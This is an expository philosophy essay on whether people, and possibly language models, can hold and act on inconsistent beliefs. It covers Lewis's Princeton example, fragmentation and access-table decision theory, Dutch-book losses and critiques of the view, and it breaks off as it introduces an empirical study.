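# Acting on Incompatible Beliefs, in People and in Learned Systems

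## What it is to hold incompatible beliefs and to act on them

A person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true and still act effectively. Philosophers ask how that is possible, and whether these states are really beliefs. Both questions also arise for machines that store information and act on it. In April 2017, a user of AskPhilosophers, a website where members of the public put questions to philosophers, imagined someone who believes that both quantum mechanics (the physics of atoms and particles) and relativity (the physics of space, time and gravity) correspond to reality. The user suggested that holding both beliefs might be an advantage, since that person could pursue both lines of inquiry at once. The user then asked whether only organic brains have this advantage, or whether someone could design a computer to hold contradictory beliefs and act on them.

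The philosopher Andrew Pessin (2017) set aside the word "belief" in his answer. He argued that anyone choosing between mutually exclusive views has to keep weighing all of them until the moment of choice. People therefore hold contradictory ideas in mind all the time, and this capacity is enough for pursuing two inquiries at once. He thought the question of when a thought becomes a belief was very complicated, and he saw little incentive to settle it. He also found it hard to imagine what would stop computers from expressing contradictory thoughts, if they can express thoughts at all.

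This reply seems right about inquiry, since a physicist can work on one theory in the morning and the other in the afternoon without believing either. But the questioner also asked about *acting* on contradictory beliefs, which takes more than considering an idea. Someone who is only considering whether the ice will hold them stays on the bank until they believe it will. Expressing an idea takes even less than considering it, since a sheet of paper can contain two contradictory sentences.

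### Inconsistency and contradiction

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs are inconsistent when they logically cannot all be true together, even if no two of them directly contradict each other. For example, someone might believe that the meeting is on Tuesday, that the holiday is on Tuesday, and that the meeting is the day after the holiday. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. Two theories are incompatible when they cannot both be true everywhere, though they may be consistent if each covers only part of the world.

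The simplest inconsistent pair is a claim and its denial, p and not-p. Believing p and also believing not-p is easily confused with believing the single claim "p and not-p", which is itself a contradiction. A person has to infer the single claim from the pair, and someone who never brings the two beliefs together never makes that inference. Donald Davidson (2004) insisted on this difference in *Problems of Rationality*. He thought that if a person keeps two contradictory propositions apart, an observer can describe that person as believing each of them without describing the person as believing a contradiction.

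Aristotle thought that nobody can believe both p and not-p, even as two separate beliefs, because these beliefs are contrary properties of one mind and nothing can have contrary properties at the same time. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, follows the logician Jan Łukasiewicz in rejecting this argument, because a contradiction between two propositions does not imply that the mental states of believing them exclude one another. A more cautious view is only that nobody can believe two things while *knowing* them to be inconsistent. Its defenders assume that a person who learns that p is false will drop the belief that p. Tarnowski objects that this is circular, because learning that p is false already means believing not-p, so the assumption amounts to the conclusion.

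### Why a contradiction need not spread

In classical logic, the system that most textbooks teach, any claim follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose that the shop is open and also that it is not open. Because the shop is open, either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese, since an either-or claim needs only one true half. But the shop is also not open, so the other half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, but explosion became the standard view only when logic took mathematical form at the end of the nineteenth.

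Nobody reasons about shops in this way. A logic specifies which conclusions follow from which premises, but people need not draw them. To reach the conclusion about cheese, a person would have to consider the two beliefs together, add an irrelevant alternative for no reason, and then trust the result instead of taking it as a sign that a premise is wrong. Scientists don't reason this way either. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus without radiating energy, although Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require them to radiate. Physicists did not use this contradiction to infer every possible claim about electrons.

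Some logicians conclude that reasoning from incompatible beliefs must follow a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every claim. A person can adopt such a logic without believing that any contradictions are true. On the most modest view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, it is a safeguard for reasoners who make mistakes. It is harder to tell whether people actually reason this way, because someone who used classical rules, drew few conclusions and gave up a premise whenever the conclusions became absurd would behave in much the same way.

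### Credence and acceptance

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers often use bets to assign the number. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. High credence may not amount to belief, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person holding a lottery ticket has a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose but still regards the matter as open. The same person believes outright that their son is at school, despite being less confident of it.

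The lottery also makes it plain that high credences in claims that cannot all be true may be perfectly coherent. If there are 10,000 tickets and exactly one wins, "this ticket will lose" deserves 0.9999 for every ticket, although one of those 10,000 claims is false. There is a limit to this. If at least one of $n$ claims must be false, coherent credences $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in them have to satisfy

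$$(1-c_1) + (1-c_2) + \dots + (1-c_n) \ge 1,$$

where each term is the credence that the claim in question is false. A large set can share out the doubt so thinly that every member looks nearly certain. With three claims, each can have a credence of two thirds at most if all are to be equal. With p and not-p, they cannot both be above one half.

Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it, so acceptance differs from confidence. It is also more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular task. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true, and may pursue another, to develop and test it, without even accepting it. Conversely, someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but refuse to take that for granted until they have checked, because a fall would be so bad. A person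 can therefore accept p for one purpose and not-p for another without having inconsistent beliefs.

### Three accounts of belief

Whether a given person believes both p and not-p depends partly on what believing is. Philosophers divide, roughly, into three camps.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a stored internal state that has that content and plays the right role. Suppose a man reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then tells his daughter when snails come up in a video. On this view, he stored a representation of the fact and later retrieved it. Someone then believes both p and not-p if they have a representation of each and can use both in inference and planning. Storing one doesn't prevent storing the other, at least if the representations resemble sentences, which a mind can alter one at a time. Contradictory beliefs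 are harder to explain if the representations resemble maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, and it is unclear how a single map could show the mountain in two places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of maps would have to allow several of them and some way to relate them. Representationalists also have to account for tacit beliefs, which people have without storing each one separately, such as the beliefs that there are fewer than 11 planets, fewer than 12, and so on.

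Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Ruth Barcan Marcus, who analysed belief as a disposition to act as if some state of affairs obtained, concluded that nobody can have contradictory beliefs, because nobody can act as if it were both raining and not raining. Her argument looks decisive against believing the single claim "p and not-p", but much less so against believing p and not-p separately. Tarnowski points out that believing not-p has to show itself in some positive behaviour and cannot consist merely in failing to act as if p. But if each belief has its own pattern of behaviour, it is dogmatic to rule out in advance that one person could display both.

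Eric Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines a man named Daniel who says with complete sincerity that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as the well paid, but who defers to engineers and talks down to the man clearing tables. Daniel can do both at once, as when he lectures a housekeeper on the evils of classism in a condescending tone. Schwitzgebel calls this an "in-between" case rather than one of two contradictory beliefs, much as one might decline to say whether a person who is brave in some ways and cowardly in others is brave. Representationalists deny that their view describes such people any less well, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's revisions to dispositionalism do not succeed.

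In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel offers "belief*" as a substitute term for machines. A system has a belief* if it has the right dispositions to behave and to move from one such state to another, whether or not it is conscious. A language model, a program trained to produce text, might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently said so when asked and often produced text that fit that answer when the fact was relevant to something else. By the same standard, a model that answered the direct question correctly but relied on another capital everywhere else would have mixed dispositions, as Daniel does.

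Interpretationists, among them Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour as rational. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, for example, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains both actions. Contradictory beliefs are awkward for this approach because the interpreter starts by assuming that the agent is consistent. Dennett responds by changing the level of explanation. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Dennett explains the mistake by a fault in the boy's arithmetic, as one might explain a stopped clock by a fault in its battery, without ascribing contradictory beliefs to him. Davidson accepts some inconsistency, provided the agent's beliefs are largely consistent. He conceives of the mind as containing several partly independent structures of belief and desire, close to what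 other philosophers call fragments.

The background may not have to be consistent, though. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a community whose members feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them, and who therefore have many contradictory beliefs. An outsider who knows about the moral code can still understand them. Tarnowski adds that if the point of ascribing beliefs is to predict what people will do, and people depart from logic in regular ways, an interpreter should take those departures into account. Interpretationists can't easily reject this argument on their own terms, and it allows them to ascribe both p and not-p whenever the pair predicts what the agent does better than any consistent set of beliefs would.

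### The puzzle about action

Suppose someone does believe both p and not-p. It is hard to explain how the two beliefs could guide what that person does.

1. A belief guides an agent to do what would satisfy its desires if the belief were true. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes that she will be at the party, he stays at home, to adapt an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. Robert Stalnaker put the same connection from the side of desire, in a definition that Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about in a world where one's beliefs were true.
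2. Beliefs do this work together. The belief that it will rain leads people to take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off the rain. So the agent needs an act that would succeed if *all* its beliefs were true.
3. If p and not-p are both among those beliefs, there is no possible situation in which all of them are true.
4. Hence no act would satisfy the agent's desires in such a situation, because there is no such situation. A logician might prefer to say that every act would, trivially. Either way the agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

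People with inconsistent beliefs still act, and often get what they want. There are four ways to explain how, and an example helps to distinguish them. A hotel clerk tells guests that the museum is closed on Mondays, but on her Monday off she sets out to visit it.

The two beliefs may guide different actions. Her belief that the museum is closed guides what she says at the desk, and her belief that it is open guides her plans for her free day. Each act makes sense in a world where the belief behind it is true, but there need not be a single world where both acts make sense. On this account, step 2 is wrong to assume that all of an agent's beliefs bear on every act. Anyone who defends the account must still explain why one belief guides her at the desk and the other on her free day.

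The two beliefs may instead affect the same action in conflicting ways. The clerk sets off, slows down, and turns round at the corner, and what she does at each moment depends on which belief has more force. The beliefs explain her behaviour by causing it, but there need not be any situation in which turning round at the corner would have got her what she wanted.

Perhaps she has only credences and no outright belief. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely that the museum is open and the walk is pleasant, going is a sensible gamble. An agent who weighs outcomes by their probability doesn't have to assume that everything it thinks likely is true. This works well for a large set of claims that cannot all be true, since each can still be highly probable, but it fails for a flat contradiction, because coherent credences in p and not-p cannot both be high. A clerk who would bet heavily on both still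 has the original problem, with incoherent credences in place of incompatible beliefs.

Finally, at least one of the states may not be a belief. The clerk may be giving guests a line from the hotel's information sheet, which she accepts for the purposes of her job, or repeating a sentence out of habit. Pessin's reply is of this kind, with "considering" in place of believing. It is the easiest of the four to give, since anyone can remove any inconsistency by refusing to call one side of it a belief. The refusal is convincing only if it is supported by something besides the inconsistency, such as evidence that she would not bet a dollar on what she tells the guests, or that she never relies on it off duty.

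## A resident with an inconsistent map of his town

The hotel clerk who tells guests one thing and plans her free day by another is an invention. The philosopher David Lewis described a real case, which was his own. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), recalled three beliefs that he used to have about Princeton, New Jersey:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railroad nearby runs roughly north–south.
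- The street and the railroad are roughly parallel.

Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so they cannot be roughly parallel. Any two of his beliefs could be true together, but not all three. When he finally considered all three together, he immediately concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. He had been right that they were parallel but wrong by about 45 degrees about the direction of each.

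Lewis reported only that different beliefs came into play in different situations. Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how he would act in each. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street. When someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the railroad or back, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on, as if the two were parallel. Each act would succeed in some possible town, but there is no possible town in which they would all succeed.

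In one place Lewis acts like a man with a sensible map of Princeton, and in another he acts like a man with a different sensible map. Putting all three of his beliefs on one list, and allowing the list to be inconsistent, doesn't explain this pattern. It would give him a single, impossible picture of the town, and Egan objects that Lewis doesn't behave like someone with an impossible picture, so far as anyone can say what that behaviour would be. He doesn't give up, choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries.

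### Beliefs in fragments

Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs formed fragments. A fragment is a consistent set of someone's beliefs that guides some of their actions but not others. One of his fragments included the belief that the street runs east–west, and another included the belief that the railroad runs north–south. The fragments overlapped, since both included the belief that the street and the railroad are parallel, but no fragment included all three beliefs.

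Lewis was inclined to allow every inference of classical logic within a fragment. For example, the fragment in which the street runs east–west and the railroad is parallel to it also includes the conclusion that the railroad runs east–west. But he did not allow inferences that take one premise from each of two disagreeing fragments. Combining "the street runs east–west" with "the railroad runs north–south" would have led him to attribute to himself the belief that the two lie at roughly a right angle. Neither fragment includes that belief, and he would have denied it wherever he was, because both fragments include the belief that the two are parallel.

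Lewis therefore defined a claim as true according to a body of beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment of it. By this definition, he believed each of the three claims about Princeton but never their conjunction. He also considered requiring a claim to be true according to every fragment. His only belief about the layout would then have been that the street and the railroad are parallel. This stricter definition makes his beliefs consistent, but it leaves out claims he would have asserted without hesitation.

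Keeping beliefs in separate fragments also prevents a contradiction from leading to arbitrary conclusions. The argument that the moon is made of cheese because a shop is both open and not open needs both premises, so no one can make it if the premises are never in the same fragment. Some logicians had proposed to block the argument by changing the rules of inference to require that a conclusion be relevant to its premises. Lewis thought that people could keep the ordinary rules as long as they applied them to one fragment at a time. He admitted that it would take a strenuous defence to show that fragmentation alone is enough.

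Lewis's ban on mixing describes what he did without noticing, not a rule he could have chosen to follow. To follow it deliberately, he would have had to know which of his beliefs disagreed, and then he could have corrected them instead. Keeping beliefs separate also has a drawback, because people fail to combine beliefs that agree, not only beliefs that conflict. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. Since the television was dead, the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity and that the whole house had lost it, but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

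A list of someone's beliefs doesn't settle how they divide into fragments. In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby imagines a man called Magellan, who has three beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street that are much like Lewis's beliefs about his own town. Magellan keeps the directions of the two streets together in one fragment and the belief that they are parallel in another. So he sometimes gives directions as if the streets were at right angles, which Lewis never does. To predict what either man will do, we have to know which of his beliefs go together and when each group guides him.

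### A table of situations

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo built a decision theory to supply this information. *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) starts from the idea that people can have information and still be unable to use it for a given purpose. A phone book sorted by name contains the same entries as one sorted by number, but someone who has only a number can quickly find the entry only in the second. Memory can be similar. In their example, Jack cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. We would predict that Jack can answer both questions if we said simply that he believes Ogden lives there, and neither if we said that he doesn't.

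Elga and Rayo therefore specify what information is available in each elicitation condition, meaning each question, task or situation that might call for it. In the full theory, which Elga and Rayo (2021) set out in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, they use the term "choice condition", and they represent one mind by a whole family of credence functions. Each condition $c$ has its own function $P_c$, which assigns a credence to every claim and obeys the laws of probability. The full list of conditions and functions is an access table. In condition $c$, the agent should choose the act $a$ with the highest expected utility according to $P_c$, which in the simplest version of decision theory is

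$$EU_c(a) = \sum_w P_c(w)\,u(a,w).$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might be, and $u(a,w)$ is how good the result of doing $a$ would be if the world were that way. An agent with only one row in the table is the perfectly unified agent of ordinary decision theory.

Lewis's table needs two rows. On Nassau Street, suppose he has a credence of 0.7 that the street runs east–west and 0.9 that the railroad is parallel to it. If both are true, the railroad cannot run north–south, so his credence that it does must be low, say 0.3. On the train, suppose he has a credence of 0.7 that the railroad runs north–south and again 0.9 that the street is parallel to it, so his credence that the street runs east–west must be low too, say 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, and Lewis was probably more confident, but moderate credences make the loss from his inconsistency easy to calculate.

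| Elicitation condition | Credence: street runs east–west | Credence: railroad runs north–south | Credence: the two are parallel | If asked for north | If going to the other one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Points across the street | Walks at right angles to the street |
| On the train or beside the tracks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Points along the tracks | Walks at right angles to the tracks |

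Lewis's behaviour follows from the table. If someone on Nassau Street offers him a dollar for pointing north, he should point across the street, because he thinks it 70 per cent likely that north lies that way. By the same reasoning, he should point along the tracks when he is on the train. When he wants to walk from one to the other, he should use the same method whichever row is true, because the street and the railroad are parallel in both.

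Each row is coherent. At least one of the three claims must be false, so coherence requires Lewis's doubts about them to add up to at least 1, and in each row they come to 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.1. If we ignored the conditions and gave him his highest credence in each claim, his doubts would total only 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, which no coherent credence function allows. The theory answers the puzzle about action by rejecting the assumption that all of an agent's beliefs bear on every act. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea of fragments in *Inquiry* (1984), held that each of a person's acts can be rational because some coherent view of the world guides it, although no single view guides them all.

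The conditions cannot always be places or times. In an example that Egan takes from Stalnaker, a man plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both in the same room and in the same minute, so his table needs separate entries for moving his own pieces and for talking about chess. Elga and Rayo's conditions allow this because they can be tasks as well as situations. Incompatible states can therefore guide someone at the same moment, as long as they guide different tasks.

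It is less clear that the states in the table are beliefs. For Lewis, a person believed something if it was true according to one fragment. Elga and Rayo reject that standard, with a good counterexample. A woman working on a crossword needs a word that ends in "MT" and cannot think of one. In the row for this task, her credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is low, because the information isn't available to her. Her credence in the denial is then high, since the two have to add up to 1. But she certainly doesn't believe that there is no such word. Elga and Rayo ascribe a belief only when a person's whole table implies enough of the behaviour typical of someone with that belief, a test they adapt from Schwitzgebel. So on their theory, Lewis, whose behaviour was divided between the street and the train, may not have fully believed that the street ran east–west, though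 the table would explain what he did equally well either way.

### What a bookmaker could win

A person whose credences change with the situation can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. On the street, Lewis has a credence of 0.7 that Nassau Street runs east–west, so he considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that returns a dollar if it does, and he buys one. On the train, he has a credence of 0.7 that it doesn't, so he pays 70 cents for a second ticket, which returns a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets pays, so he gets back $1.00 of the $1.40 he spent and loses 40 cents whichever way the street runs.

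Neither purchase looks foolish when he makes it. If the bookmaker asks 69 cents instead, Lewis expects to gain a cent on each ticket, yet he still loses 38 cents on the pair. In general, if an agent pays $x$ for a dollar bet on p in one condition and $y$ for a dollar bet on not-p in another, the agent's certain loss is

$$x + y - 1.$$

If $x$ and $y$ add up to less than 1, the bookmaker can buy the tickets from the agent instead of selling them, and the agent loses $1 - x - y$. The agent avoids a sure loss only when the two prices add up to 1, as they do when both come from one coherent credence function.

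To profit from this, the bookmaker needs to know only that Lewis's credence in p depends on where Lewis is, and in which place it is higher. He doesn't need to know which way Nassau Street runs. If he mixes up the places, he will offer the ticket on not-p in the street and the ticket on p on the train. Lewis will pay only 30 cents for each, so the bookmaker will collect 60 cents, pay out a dollar and lose 40 cents. Offering both tickets in one place won't work either, because Lewis will buy one at 70 cents and refuse the other. The bookmaker could discover the pattern by asking Lewis for his prices in both places. But he would have to reach Lewis on the train without reminding him of the street, and the first ticket, which Lewis would still have in his pocket, might remind him.

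Anyone who changes their mind can end up with the same pair of tickets. Suppose a woman buys a ticket on p on Monday, then sees a map on Tuesday that makes her doubt p. She may sensibly pay 70 cents for a ticket on not-p, though she too will have spent $1.40 to get back a dollar. But the bookmaker could not have planned on this, since he didn't know what the map would show, and he can't do it to her again on Wednesday unless something changes her mind back. Lewis, however, goes back to his old prices every time he returns to the street, so ten trips would cost him four dollars.

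### When a divided mind does better

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that fragmentation can be better than unity even for an agent with unlimited processing power, because some of our ways of forming beliefs, including perception, may be unreliable. An agent who cannot get rid of an unreliable mechanism benefits if the beliefs it produces stay in one part of the mind. The agent then doesn't use them as premises for conclusions about everything else, and they misdirect only some of what the agent does.

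Suppose, contrary to fact, that the map of Princeton that Lewis relied on while on the street was correct, but that the movement of the train gave him a false sense of direction that he couldn't help trusting. In a week he makes twelve decisions that depend on direction, ten on the street and two on the train. He gets two wrong if his mind is fragmented, all twelve wrong if it is unified and the false sense of direction prevails, and none wrong if it is unified and the correct map prevails. So Egan's argument depends on which unified state the agent would otherwise be in. Being unified and correct is still the best of the three, but Egan claims that an agent with imperfect ways of forming beliefs may not have that option.

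A man who relies on the false sense of direction everywhere has coherent credences, so no bookmaker can sell him a pair of tickets that is certain to lose him money. But he still gets all twelve decisions wrong. Coherence protects him only from that kind of loss, and he might reasonably prefer a small risk of it to being consistently mistaken about where he is going.

Egan suggests, more tentatively, that fragments may also help with beliefs that a person cannot live by. A student might become convinced in a philosophy class that there is no such thing as causation, and then play billiards, which is hard to do without assuming that one ball will move another. It may be rational for her to keep the philosophical belief for the seminar room and the ordinary one for the billiard table. But it is less obvious than in Lewis's case that both are beliefs, since she may just be defending a position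 in class.

### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby thinks the theory of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it should explain. He asks what connects belief with action if people don't always act on their beliefs. The natural answer is that someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But Norby finds no account of what makes a fragment active, other than that its beliefs are guiding what you do. If that is all "active" means, the supposed law is only that you are disposed to act as if p is true when you are disposed to act as if p is true. One could replace "active" with the circumstances in which psychologists have found that people use a belief, but Norby replies that those circumstances would then explain the behaviour without the fragments.

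Egan, Elga and Rayo all recognise the danger that a theorist who may add a row to the table for every act can fit any behaviour. If we observe twenty of Lewis's acts and write twenty rows, the table will match them perfectly but predict nothing. Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to account for most of the agent's rational behaviour, but coarse enough for the table to describe that behaviour systematically.

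Lewis's table meets this requirement rather well. Its conditions are "on Nassau Street" and "on the train", and an observer can tell which one Lewis is in before seeing what he does. We can also use the table to predict acts that weren't used to construct it. On Nassau Street, he should expect the sun to set at one end of the street. On the train, he should expect the evening sun to come through the windows on one side, and should sit on the other side if he wants shade. If he chose a seat without regard to the sun, or expected to see it set beyond the end of the line, the table would be wrong, so it does more than repeat what he has already done.

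Norby could still say that the places provide the explanation. But the table also implies that several beliefs change together. When Lewis boards the train, his opinions about the street, the railroad, north and the sunset should all shift at once, and explaining each belief separately would give no reason to expect that. Norby doubts that beliefs come in such groups. Whether people recall a particular memory depends on how recently and how often they have used it, and on whether something present reminds them of it. Those factors vary from one memory to the next. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of their beliefs about octopuses but not their beliefs about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both.

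Elga and Rayo avoid this dispute by remaining neutral about how the mind works. They compare their tables to ordinary credences, which a theorist can also ascribe without knowing how a brain produces them. Their position is consistent, but it can't explain why certain beliefs should change together. They can only report that the beliefs do so when a short table turns out to be accurate. Egan notes that other defenders of fragments require them to match something in the way a mind actually stores information. Psychologists could refute that view by showing that nothing of the kind exists, but the view could also explain why the table has the rows it has. Norby's charge of triviality is right about the bare statement that people act on whichever fragment is active, but not about a short table with independently described conditions, if one fits the person.

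His other objection concerns acceptance. Norby thinks that once the claim about active fragments has no content, a defender can say only that someone who believes p will in *some* circumstances act as if p is true. But that is also true of people who don't believe p. Suppose you tell me a man with a gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I don't correct you, and I go on talking about the man with the gold tooth. During the conversation I act as if the tooth is gold, because I accept the claim for a purpose without believing it. The theory seems unable to distinguish me from someone who believes the claim in one fragment. The student who denies causation in class raises the same problem.

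Elga and Rayo can reply that belief requires a wider range of behaviour than just talk. On the train, Lewis would tell a stranger that the tracks run north–south, bet on it, choose his seat by it and be surprised by a compass that showed otherwise. If you interrupted our conversation and offered me a bet that the tooth was gold, I would refuse it, and a jeweller's report that it was brass wouldn't surprise me. So my behaviour is divided even within the conversation, while Lewis's is uniform while he is on the train. This is the kind of behavioural difference Norby asks for. The table doesn't automatically show it, though, because a theorist could give my polite talk its own row, with a high credence that the tooth is gold. Elga and Rayo need their separate test for belief to exclude that row.

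Lewis's reaction when he noticed the conflict is further evidence. He changed his mind immediately, as people do when they find that they have made a mistake. Egan's friend, who had gone upstairs to use a computer that had no power, might well have slapped their forehead. But if you pointed out that I had been calling a tooth gold while knowing that it wasn't, I would have nothing to correct. Neither test draws a sharp line. The hotel clerk might use her belief that the museum is closed only to answer guests, and the narrower its use, the more it looks like something she merely accepts. But Norby's objection requires that nothing in a person's behaviour separates the two attitudes, and a good deal in Lewis's behaviour does.

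### Reasoning inside a fragment

A different difficulty concerns what happens within a single fragment. Elga and Rayo designed their theory mainly for people whose logic is imperfect, which is everyone. Ordinary decision theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, however complicated. It seems enough to require less, namely that nobody should be more confident in a claim than in something that obviously follows from it. But many proofs consist entirely of obvious steps. If $A_1$ obviously implies $A_2$, which obviously implies $A_3$, and so on up to $A_n$, then a credence function $q$ that respects each step has to satisfy

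$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n).$$

If a single credence function respects every obvious step in a proof from $A_1$ to $A_n$, it also respects the implication from $A_1$ to $A_n$, even if nobody could see that implication at a glance. Elga and Rayo instead use several credence functions and spread the steps over different rows of the table.

They illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's companion, John Watson. Professor Moriarty arranges for Watson to receive an offer: for £5, he can buy a bet that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is

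$$((S \wedge \neg W) \vee S) \wedge (\neg(W \wedge S) \wedge ((S \wedge W) \vee W)).$$

The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". If Watson thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the sentence is true, the bet looks profitable. But the sentence is a contradiction. The first part is true only if it is sunny, the last part is true only if it is windy, and the middle part rules out its being both. In the model, Watson discovers this by attending to one piece of the sentence at a time. Attending to a piece gives him the information about how "and", "or" and "not" work in it, and he updates every row of his table accordingly. After enough pieces, his credence in the whole sentence is zero, and he declines the bet.

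Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the problem arises again within each row. Elga and Rayo represent the information in a row by possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways for things to be. They follow Stalnaker in treating ignorance of logic as ignorance about sentences. A logical truth holds in every world, so nobody can be unsure of it, but a person can fail to realise that a particular sentence expresses it. Suppose an agent knows, within one fragment, that the sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ are true, and also knows the general rule that joining two true sentences with "and" produces a true sentence.

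1. In every world that the fragment leaves open, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are true and the rule holds.
2. So "$S_1$ and $S_2$" is true in all of those worlds, which means that the agent knows it.
3. The rule applies again to $S_2$ and this new sentence, so the agent also knows "$S_2$ and ($S_1$ and $S_2$)".
4. The same reasoning works for every later step, and for other rules as well.

With two or three premises and a couple of rules, the agent already knows theorems that no human could work out. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. The chain of inequalities that Elga and Rayo used against a single credence function works equally well against each function in their table.

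Elga and Rayo could reply by dividing the mind further, so that the premises and the rule are never in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang answer that people would then fail at the simplest reasoning. Someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and we would have no reason to expect them to conclude that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo might instead deny that anyone has the rule in its general form, but students learn such rules in their first logic course. A third possible reply is that the agent isn't attending to the conclusion. That is hard to maintain when the conclusion is "$S_2$ and ($S_1$ and $S_2$)" and the agent is attending to both of its parts and to the rule.

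Elga and Rayo concede that their model is too demanding even in simple cases. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The model requires the player to have a credence of exactly 16/52 that it will be one or the other, because there are 4 aces, 13 hearts and one card that is both. We would often forgive a player for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo call the model a toy and expect a realistic account of what is obvious to people to be messy. This concession limits what they claim for the theory, but it doesn't answer Bjerring and Tang's argument, which applies wherever possible worlds represent the contents of a fragment and the agent knows a general rule.

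Others think the problem lies in the steps of reasoning. The philosopher Soysal, whom *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, observes that a chess player still knows the rules and the position of the pieces during a game. The player has all the information in one place and still misses the winning move. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops an alternative from a machine that Stalnaker imagined. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. These two facts determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine's behavior can't depend on that until an engineer adds a third component to compare the two results. Stalnaker used the machine to support his account of fragments. On the alternative reading, the machine's problem is a missing processing step rather than a divided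 view of the numbers.

That explains well why someone fails to draw a conclusion, but it explains Lewis's case less well. He did reach a conclusion about which way was north, and he reached a different one on the train. A missing step would explain why he didn't notice the conflict, but not why he relied on the direction of the street in one place and the direction of the railroad in the other.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), is sympathetic to fragments but thinks they are a crude simplification. He gives the example of making a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. He already knew where each piece could go, so an explanation of his mistake would tell him nothing new. In such cases, he says, people can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but they fail with seven or eight. The models of fragmentation that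 he knows don't explain this. If all eight facts are in one fragment, the player should see the checkmate, and if they are in eight fragments, the player should be unable to combine even two. Schwarz thinks the real problem is retrieving information in the form a task requires from a memory that stores it in many other forms. Elga and Rayo's phone book example already suggests this. Schwarz isn't sure that any simple theory will describe how people do it.

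The theory of fragments explains Lewis's mistake more easily than it explains a missed checkmate. The mistake involved three beliefs, few enough for anyone to combine, so a limit on how much he could combine at once does not explain it. He had simply never had an occasion to think of all three together, such as a request to draw the street, the railroad and a compass arrow on one sheet of paper.

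## An experiment on inconsistent beliefs about everyday facts

Lewis described his mistake about Princeton after he had corrected it, so nobody could question him while he still held all three beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, set out to find people in that state. They knew of no systematic evidence that anyone holds inconsistent beliefs at a single moment, and they proposed three criteria for it:

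- One person gives inconsistent answers, with no opportunity to learn anything new between them.
- The answers plausibly report what the person believes, and are not guesses.
- The person acknowledges the inconsistency, which makes it unlikely that they just misread a question.

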